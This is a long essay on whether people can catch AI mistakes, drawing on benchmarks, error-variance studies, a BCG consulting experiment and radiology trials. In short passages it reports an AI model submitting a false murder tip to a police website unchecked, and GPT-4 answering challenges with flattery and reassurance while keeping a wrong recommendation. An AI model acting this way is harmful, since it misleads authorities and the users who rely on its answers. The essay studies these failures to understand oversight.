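The September figures are less certain than the others because they come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard. Tabbit marks its page on Fable 5.1 as unverified because it couldn't recheck the original. In mid-November, the introduction on SimpleBench's own site still listed Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%. That score dates from June, when Fable overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%, according to Doroshenko in a newsletter on benchmark records. A model has probably passed the human baseline, but the benchmark's own introduction doesn't yet show this.

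The improvement hasn't been steady. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, slightly below GPT-5's 56.7%, although a gap that small could be chance on 200 questions. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, below the older GPT-4 Turbo and barely above the 16.7% expected from random guessing. Its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 10.7%, which is below chance, so it must favor the wrong options rather than guess at random.

### How strong is the human baseline?

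According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if every answer were independent, chance could move the average by about five percentage points in either direction. All three September scores in the table fall within that range, so scoring "above the human baseline" shows little more than that a model did about as well as these nine people.

The leaderboard also gives a highest human score of 95.4%, but this is weak evidence that a careful person is still well ahead of the models. The nine people answered only 25 questions each, so even if they were all equally able, the best score among them would be expected to reach about 95% by chance.

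The test conditions probably helped the participants. They could use pen and paper, were asked to spend about three minutes on each question, and knew that there might be traps. The models got some help too, because the standard prompt, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces, tells them that they "always pick the most realistic answer". When 10,000 people saw the car wash question with no warning, only 71.5% said to drive. Someone glancing at a chatbot's reply at work is probably more like those people than like a SimpleBench participant.

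These scores affect how much a human reviewer can help. Suppose a person who is right 83.7% of the time reviews a model's answers on a 204-question test and replaces every answer they disagree with. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they would correct about 100 of o1-preview's answers and replace 14 correct ones with wrong ones. With Claude Fable 5.1, they would correct about 23 and make 29 wrong, so in two years the same review would have gone from very useful to slightly harmful.

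A sanity check could still help if the model's remaining mistakes were glaring. Fable 5.1 missed about 27 questions, but its score doesn't show whether those questions also confused people. If they did, even the estimate of 23 corrections is too high.

### Asking about the car wash again

The car wash question shows how errors come and go as companies update their models, though it is less useful as a measure of general progress. On May 3, 2026, Christopher Horrocks recorded 51 new runs through consumer chat products in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. In the question, the car wash was 100 feet away. The models failed in 21 runs and gave a clean, correct answer in 11. Horrocks graded the other 19 in between, as either near-passes or too wordy.

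Four versions of GPT, from 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word when their "thinking" mode was off, including the remark that driving 100 feet would be "more trouble than it's worth". With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 got it right. Horrocks infers that the four models share a response path. Whatever the cause, a user who asked one version to check another would have received the same mistake twice.

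Newer versions didn't always do better. In April, DeepSeek's R1 reached the right answer, then classified the question as a riddle and changed its answer to "walk". In May it still classified the question as a riddle but kept the right answer. By contrast, Mistral's older model was right in two of three modes in March, but its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, was right in none.

Each of these results comes from one run per mode, which is weak evidence of a change. Wunderlich had found that GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten. A model with that success rate would fail one test and pass the next about 21% of the time without any update. The four identical GPT answers are harder to explain by chance.

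Wording also matters. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* polled 35 models, of which 22 still chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a smaller poll, offered the options to walk or to "take my car", and all six models chose the car. They included GPT-5.4, which had failed Horrocks's test both with and without thinking. Mentioning the car in the answer option may have been enough of a hint.

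One of the six, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, supported its answer by describing the car wash test and naming models that pass it. Once a model can look up the trick, a right answer no longer shows that it would notice the same problem in a new situation. Horrocks's runs also predate GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable models, so they don't cover the strongest systems of late 2026. Only ten of SimpleBench's questions are public, so its scores are better evidence that models have improved in general and haven't just learned a few famous examples.

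### Random mistakes and consistent ones

The four identical answers from GPT and the seven out of ten from GPT-5 are different kinds of failure. A consistent error recurs every time someone asks, but a random error may disappear on the next attempt. Schneier and Sanders thought of AI mistakes as scattered, while Baeza-Yates called them systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each kind there is.

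Their method asks a model the same question many times and splits its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are nearly all random.

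The car wash results make a convenient example. On a question with two options, if a model is right with probability q, one simple version of the measure gives:

- error = 1 − q
- bias² = (1 − q)²
- variance = q(1 − q)

GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so its error of 0.3 splits into 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 0.7. GPT-5.2 was wrong all ten times, so its error is entirely bias and its error-incoherence is 0.

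If someone asked GPT-5 the question 11 times and took the majority answer, it would be right about 92% of the time. GPT-5.2 would probably say "walk" every time. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. Repetition can therefore remove many random errors without a person, but catching a consistent error requires a checker that doesn't share it, which might be a person or a sufficiently different model.

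The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions and programming. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. Some of this effect arises because models reason longer about harder questions. But even when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors were more random in the longer half of its answers than in the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

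When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. So longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the randomness. An unusually long answer may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. If so, checkers could use length to decide which answers to look at first.

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions, using how long the largest model reasoned about each question as a measure of difficulty. Larger models did better, and the errors they still made on the easiest questions were more consistent. Their errors on the hardest questions were about as random as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy.

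This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to check an AI's answer by asking it twice, because a large model is more likely to repeat its mistakes on easy questions. People would most readily spot mistakes on questions they find easy, but these exam questions were easy for the model and may not be easy for people. The models are also from 2025, and the size comparison covers a single family, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

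Asking again is also harder when an AI agent acts in the world. It can write five drafts of an email and choose the best, but it can't take back an email after sending it.

### A sign error and a false murder tip

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month.

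A misplaced minus sign can undo a long proof. The error is subtle, and human mathematicians make it too. A sanity check wouldn't have caught it, because finding it usually means following the argument line by line. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only errors found within a day. According to the Xena Project in November, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A proof checker is a better safeguard against errors like a misplaced sign than a quick human look.

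The other mistake was much cruder. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Almost anyone asked to approve that submission would have recognised the mistake and refused, but nobody was checking when it could have been stopped. This error is weak evidence about the most capable models, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But companies often use small models for routine work because they are cheap, so many of the systems people use will be weaker than the most capable ones.

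### What a perfect score leaves open

Models now get perfect scores on some benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score can't show that a model never fails, because a limited number of test tasks can only put an upper limit on its likely failure rate on similar tasks.

Suppose a model makes a certain kind of error with probability p each time someone uses it. If the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

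(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model makes no errors in n trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). After 1,000 trials without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, that would be 3,000 errors a day.

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per million daily uses |
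|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But small tests usually miss rare errors. If a model made one disastrous mistake per million uses, a test of 1,000 trials would miss it 99.9% of the time.

The rule also requires trials that are independent and resemble normal use. SimpleBench runs each question five times, so a perfect score would cover about 1,000 answers but only about 200 different situations. For errors that depend on the situation, the limit would be close to 1.5%, not 0.3%. But SimpleBench's authors chose its questions because they were hard for models, so its error rate would overstate how often a model fails on ordinary requests.

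Ordinary use can provide far more trials than any benchmark. Waymo's cars, for example, have driven 271 million miles, enough to measure how often even a rare kind of crash happens. But crashes leave a record, and if a chatbot gave one user in a million an absurd answer about their medication, nobody might notice.

### Are the famous examples fixed within months?

It is reasonable to argue that this worry is out of date. People find an embarrassing error, it spreads online, and the next model gets it right. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzle tests introduced earlier, show how quickly a large gap can close. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the best result on July 24, 2026, was 30.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, which was on the SimpleBench leaderboard by early September, later scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says the model used its actions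 more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

On this view, if someone designs a human check around today's errors, those errors will be gone before the training is finished. The SimpleBench scores are stronger evidence for this than any single fix, because the gains are large and most of the benchmark's questions are private.

Other errors have lasted longer. Retrained attackers were still beating KataGo with rings of stones in 2024, and vision models with their reasoning switched off were still miscounting the parts of altered animals in 2026. A company can fairly easily correct a model's answer to a famous question, but it is harder to correct its errors on every picture or board position that it gets wrong for the same reason.

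An error can be fixed only after someone notices it, so quick fixes also help a checker less than they seem to. Until then, the checker has to recognise a mistake that isn't on any list of known errors.

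## Consultants using GPT-4 on a task it got wrong

The third premise of the case for sanity checks is that people recognise an AI's mistakes with little effort. A mid-2023 experiment at the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested something close to this by giving consultants a business problem that most of them could solve alone, along with an AI that tended to get it wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in the journal Organization Science in March 2026, two and a half years after a widely read working paper.

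### Two sets of tasks and three conditions

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level, and all were early in their careers. The researchers gave 385 of them a series of tasks that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, could do well. The other 373 worked on a case that BCG had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Everyone first did a similar task without AI so that the researchers could measure their skill.

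Within each group, the researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- no AI
- GPT-4
- GPT-4 plus an "overview", about half an hour of training in how to prompt it

The consultants had good reason to try, because taking part counted towards their annual bonuses and BCG told supervisors which of them had finished in the top 20%.

### Large gains on the shoe tasks

The first group developed a new shoe for a fictional company. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas for a neglected sport or market, dividing customers into segments and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and received grades about 32% higher. BCG's own account and the working paper both put the gain in quality at 40%. In the published analysis, consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved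 by 31% and those in the top half by 11%, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

Editing GPT-4's drafts didn't seem to help. BCG found that for each additional 10% by which a consultant's final answer differed from GPT-4's draft, the answer ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality. This is only a correlation, and weaker consultants may have edited more, but it is consistent with the earlier calculation for full review by a weaker reviewer.

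### The case of the three clothing brands

The second group advised Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. The consultants had up to an hour to write a note telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders.

The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews showed that the obvious conclusion from its figures was wrong. To give an invented example, the figures might show the children's brand growing fastest, while one manager mentions that most of this growth came from a school uniform contract that has just ended. Someone who connected the two would choose a different brand. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, GPT-4 processed the figures correctly in the real case but missed the clue in the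 interviews.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the note, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right about 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than the control group. The paper's abstract says they were "19% less likely" to be right, but the relative drop is 23%, the figure BCG uses.

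The consultants with GPT-4 saved time, but less than an hour for each extra mistake. The group without the overview saved about 7 minutes per person and was wrong 14 percentage points more often, so it saved 49 minutes for each extra wrong recommendation. The group with the overview saved 47 minutes for each one. An hour of a junior consultant's time is worth far less than a good decision about which brand to invest in. Time pressure doesn't explain the mistakes, since people in both groups finished with about half of their hour left on average.

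### Wrong notes that read well

Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each note for how clear, persuasive and well structured it was. Consultants with GPT-4 got higher scores whether or not they had chosen the right brand.

When graded on how well they were argued, correct notes by consultants without AI averaged about 6 out of 10, and wrong ones averaged 5.3. Access to GPT-4 raised the score of a wrong note by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7. A manager who judged the notes by their arguments would therefore tend to prefer a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a correct one written without it. The exact gap is uncertain because only about 20 people in the control group got the case wrong.

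GPT-4's arguments also convinced many of the consultants themselves. Many told BCG that they had found its reasons very convincing.

### A subtle error, so a poor test of sanity checks

This experiment provides little evidence about absurd errors, although people often cite it to show that human oversight fails. The error was subtle, because recommending any one of a company's three brands is plausible. It was also too common among people to count as non-human, since 15.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose wrongly too. A manager who read the notes and vetoed only gross errors would have approved nearly all the wrong recommendations. Experiments that plant errors of varying obviousness are a better test of whether people catch gross ones.

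The brand case is more informative about full review, which is needed to catch subtle errors. The researchers assigned consultants to the conditions at random, so the control group shows roughly how the others would have done without GPT-4. About 206 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 should have been able to solve the case, but only 159 did. At least 47 people therefore failed to solve a problem they could probably have solved without it. The true number is higher if GPT-4 helped anyone who would otherwise have failed.

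Consultants using GPT-4 did worse than consultants working without it, but probably much better than GPT-4 would have done alone. BCG made the case complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. If that answer was always wrong, a firm that simply used it would have been right 0% of the time, compared with 65% when a consultant was involved. This is a rough estimate because the study had no GPT-4-only condition.

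The second comparison is the relevant one for a firm that has already decided to use an AI. But it doesn't settle whether to check an AI that is more accurate than the people checking it, because GPT-4 was much less accurate than the consultants on this task.

### The warning didn't help

According to BCG, during the overview the trainers showed consultants in the brand case an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such problems. These consultants then did about 11 percentage points worse than those who used GPT-4 without training.

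That difference could be due to chance, since it was statistically significant only at the 10% level. A rough 95% range for the training's effect runs from 22 points worse to 1 point better, so it is unclear whether the training did harm, but it almost certainly didn't help much.

BCG suspects that the training made people overconfident. The session also taught them how to get more out of GPT-4, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the warning. A more specific warning might have worked better. Novice Go players can learn to defend against ring attacks because someone has told them what to look for, but these consultants knew only that GPT-4 sometimes reasons badly. "Check whether the interviews contradict the spreadsheet" would have been more useful advice, but whoever gave it would have to know where the error was.

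### Three ways of working with GPT-4

Some of the researchers later studied how the 244 consultants had used GPT-4 in the brand case. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe three styles:

- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with GPT-4 throughout, questioning its output and asking for revisions.
- "Centaurs" (14%) did the main analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for specific jobs.
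- "Self-automators" (27%) handed over the whole task and changed little or nothing in the result.

Centaurs were the most accurate. One asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A person who works this way reaches their own conclusion instead of relying on GPT-4's. But there were only about 34 centaurs, and they chose to work this way, so they may have been better or more careful analysts to begin with.

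Laziness can't explain all the mistakes. Of the 244 consultants, 85 recommended the wrong brand and about 66 were self-automators. Even if every self-automator was wrong, at least 19 others went wrong while working more actively. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, points out in Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* that self-automation may be more common in ordinary offices, since these consultants knew that researchers were watching.

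Some cyborgs tried to check GPT-4's answer by asking GPT-4 itself. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 consultants who questioned its recommendation. At first, GPT-4 produced more statistics in favour of the same brand. When they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances, then a wider range of arguments, but it didn't change its recommendation. The researchers didn't vary GPT-4's tone, so the study can't show how many people would have found the right answer with more neutral replies. Newer models may also respond differently to a challenge.

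Still, this kind of check has the same weakness as asking a model twice, since the model will probably repeat a consistent error. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. A colleague who had used GPT-4 on the same case might not be a much more independent check. BCG reports that in the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 produced ideas that were 41% less diverse than those of consultants without it.

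### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks that an AI does well and tasks that seem about as hard but that it does badly. GPT-4 was good at generating ideas, for example, but could fail at basic arithmetic. The researchers also describe the frontier as the line between tasks on which AI improves people's work and tasks on which it makes their work worse. The two definitions differ slightly, because an AI's error does less harm when people notice it.

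A jagged frontier is a problem mainly when people can't see it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, makes the point that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable. To see how much this might cost, suppose that an AI raises a consultant's success rate by 10 percentage points on four-fifths of tasks and lowers it by 19 points on the rest. Using the AI for everything changes the average success rate by:

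0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 19 = 4.2 percentage points

A consultant who could recognise beforehand which tasks the AI would get wrong, and did those without it, would gain 8 points. Without knowing which tasks those were, the consultant would still benefit from using the AI, but would gain only a little over half as much.

The BCG experiment can't show that good results on easy tasks make people too trusting of the AI on hard ones. Different people did the 18 shoe tasks and the brand case, so nobody had seen GPT-4 succeed at the shoe tasks before it failed at the brand case.

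*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to a jagged pattern once they have seen it. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

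People bid less after seeing more failures, an average of 27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five. But failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, since a tool that fails at easy things seems harder to predict.

The bids also fell less than the tool's record would justify. A participant who expected it to keep succeeding at the same rate should have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but actual bids dropped by 6. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts, and some may have doubted their ability to do so. Participants were told about every failure, so the experiment measures how people respond to known errors, not whether they notice them.

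Anthis and colleagues suggest that strange errors may not bother people if the pattern is clear. For example, calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, and nobody finds this confusing. The consultants had no clear pattern to rely on, because a wrong analysis from GPT-4 looked much like a right one.

### How far the result generalises

The 19-point fall comes from a single case, which the researchers and BCG chose after several rounds of testing. It estimates how much worse consultants did when GPT-4 was wrong in one particular way, not how often GPT-4 was wrong in normal consulting work. More senior consultants might have noticed the error.

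Also, the consultants' job was to write a good note with a tool they were free to ignore. Nobody asked them to look for mistakes in a finished analysis, as an auditor would. An auditor might be more suspicious, but would probably have less than an hour for each note and wouldn't necessarily read the interviews.

A later experiment by BCG (2024) came a little closer to auditing. Its 480 consultants each did two of three short data-science tasks. One of the three was to validate statistical analyses that ChatGPT had produced. This still differs from the brand case, because the tasks were meant to go beyond the consultants' existing skills, and the consultants could use ChatGPT to help check ChatGPT's analyses.

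There is a closer parallel in medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an LLM. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so on average the help was good. The table shows what they did when their own answer differed from the LLM's, depending on whether they thought that at least one of its cited sources supported it:

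| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: switched to the LLM's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

The physicians trusted the LLM's answer more when they judged that its citations supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Some may have seen support in a source because they already found the answer convincing. But the pattern resembles the brand case, in which the consultants accepted a wrong answer that came with seemingly good reasons.

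Nobody seems to have published a test of newer models on the brand case. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably solve it. BCG says consultants could reach the right answer by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through, and newer reasoning models think problems through without being prompted. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as models improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on many well-specified tasks, but that its abilities are still uneven and people keep an advantage in areas such as reliability over long tasks.

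If so, the exact figures from 2023 will matter less than how people behave when a usually reliable model gives them a plausible wrong answer. Repeating the experiment would require a new case that current models get wrong. Adding a group that uses the AI's answer unchanged, one that audits a finished note, and one that chooses a brand before seeing the AI's choice would also help. These groups would show how much human review improves on the AI's work, and whether it helps more when the reviewer reaches a conclusion first.

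## Radiologists reading scans with an AI

In the brand case, GPT-4 was probably much less accurate than the consultants who used it. In radiology, by contrast, some AI systems now read scans better than many specialists do, yet a doctor usually still signs the report. By early 2026, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

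### An AI that beat 78% of the radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

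The researchers varied what the radiologists saw besides the X-ray:

- nothing else
- the AI's predictions
- the patient's history, including the treating doctor's notes and lab results
- both

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Its only input was the image. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, who also saw the patient's history.

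If the AI were shown one X-ray with a condition and one without, it would give the higher probability to the one with the condition about 85% of the time. That made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have raised that 85% to 88%.

The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the panel's. It also made them about 4% slower. The patient's history did reduce their average distance from the panel's answers, by 4%.

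### What the doctor knows and the AI doesn't

Patient history is another reason for human review, even when the AI makes no strange mistakes. A cloudy area on an X-ray might be pus from pneumonia or blood from a tumour, and cancer is more likely if the patient has no cough. An AI that sees only the image can reach the wrong diagnosis even if it interprets the image perfectly.

A sanity check wouldn't catch this error, because "pneumonia" is a reasonable reading of the image. To catch it, the doctor would have to weigh the patient's history against the AI's answer, which is a full review. The doctor's advantage also lasts only as long as the AI lacks the history. Agarwal and colleagues say that privacy rules make patient histories hard to collect for training, but a hospital that solved this problem could give the AI the history too.

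### Why the AI's predictions didn't help

The average includes two opposite effects. The predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt their performance when it was unsure. A radiologist who correctly combined the predictions with their own assessment would not do worse on average in either situation, because they could ignore any prediction that added no information.

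Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. With their estimates filled in, the model is roughly:

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds before

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be for a patient with the condition than for one without it. Someone who updated perfectly would have a multiplier of 1 for both the AI's evidence and their own opinion. The much lower multiplier for the AI means that radiologists gave it too little weight compared with their own opinion. The paper calls this "automation neglect".

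The other error is that radiologists treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had analyzed the same X-ray they had. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, the AI estimates 30% for one patient, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow estimates 50%. Taken alone, the AI's 30% is a warning, at three times the usual rate. But the AI has processed the same shadow and given a lower estimate, so the radiologist should perhaps lower the 50%. If the AI's percentages are reliable, the fitted model predicts that the radiologist will instead raise it to about 59%.

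The data show the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

These are averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

### Giving each case to the AI or the doctor

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it.

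The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, with a radiologist's reading priced at $10, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, a radiologist should take part in about half of the cases, usually without the AI. Radiologists who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading should work with the AI much more often, so better training might change the conclusion.

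Under this arrangement, nobody would look at the X-rays on which the AI is most confident, so a gross error there could go unnoticed. The study's averages include any such errors in its sample, but the sample had only 324 patients. Even if the AI made no gross errors on them, the true rate of gross errors could be as high as 0.9%, by the rule of three. A quick sanity check of the confident cases might help, but the experiment didn't test one.

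### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

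The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column can be calculated from the other two because 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct.

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
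| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| AI's suggestions, unchecked | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The radiologists in this study also changed about a fifth of the AI's correct suggestions, though people usually cite the study for the drop in accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists. Because of these changes, the two less experienced groups did worse overall than the unchecked AI, even though it was wrong 30% of the time. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and the very experienced group had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 80% and the AI 95%.

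Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI wasn't real, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the error rate was far higher than in clinical use. The figures also compare mammograms with correct suggestions to different mammograms with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include that comparison. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI the first time. The other three times, a sham AI gave them results that were wrong for the same 12 patients.

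| | No AI | Wrong AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 patients) | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |
| False alarms (8 patients) | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the result. The radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI drew a box around the suspicious areas it reported. They raised slightly fewer false alarms when they believed the AI's result would not be kept in the patient's file.

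The cancers the AI missed are especially relevant to whether people can easily recognise gross errors. Radiologists working alone almost never missed these four cancers, so an AI that called the X-rays normal came close to making non-human errors. With the AI's wrong result in front of them, the radiologists caught between two-thirds and four-fifths of these cancers, but missed many that they would have found alone. The exact rates are uncertain because the analysis included only five radiologists, giving 20 readings of these cancers per session.

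### Real errors from commercial systems

Similar problems occur with real AI errors. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial system for detecting aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. The system's mistakes were real, but the researchers selected 20 scans so that half contained a false alarm.

At spots that an AI had wrongly flagged as aneurysms, three inexperienced doctors were sure there was no aneurysm in 63% of readings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. For three very experienced doctors, the figure was 63% with and without the AI. The AI also helped the inexperienced doctors find real aneurysms, raising their detection rate from 69% to 100%. Two participants said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI's finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

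Cancers that the AI misses may be harder to catch, because nothing on the scan draws attention to them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. They found a median of 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but 39% with a commercial AI that had missed them. They also looked at the scans less closely when they used the AI.

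These experiments don't show how often radiologists make mistakes in practice, because the researchers invented the AI's errors or chose cases where the AI was wrong unusually often. Radiologists may miss a larger share of the AI's errors in practice. A doctor who sees an AI fail on a third of cases has a reason to become suspicious, whereas one who sees it fail once a month may stop looking carefully.

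Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is consistent with the evidence that they also follow its mistakes. Someone who moves only a quarter of the way towards the AI's answer gains too little when the AI is right, and still moves in the wrong direction when it is wrong.

### AI in breast screening

Large screening studies better reflect ordinary use, and their results are much more encouraging. In many European programmes, two people read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. Lund University explains that the AI sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for the readers.

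The German and Danish figures in the table come from a review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The German and Danish studies weren't randomised, so other differences may explain part of their gains.

| | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 |

In the Swedish trial, AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers appeared per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 1.76 without it, so the extra detection didn't come with more missed cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

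MASAI shows that adding AI to human readers helps. But no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the readers add.

### What doctors do when they can overrule the AI

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. The study used past mammograms from 50,000 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. If the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of human readers decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. At one of the two centres, a pair also reviewed every recall on which the AI and the first reader agreed.

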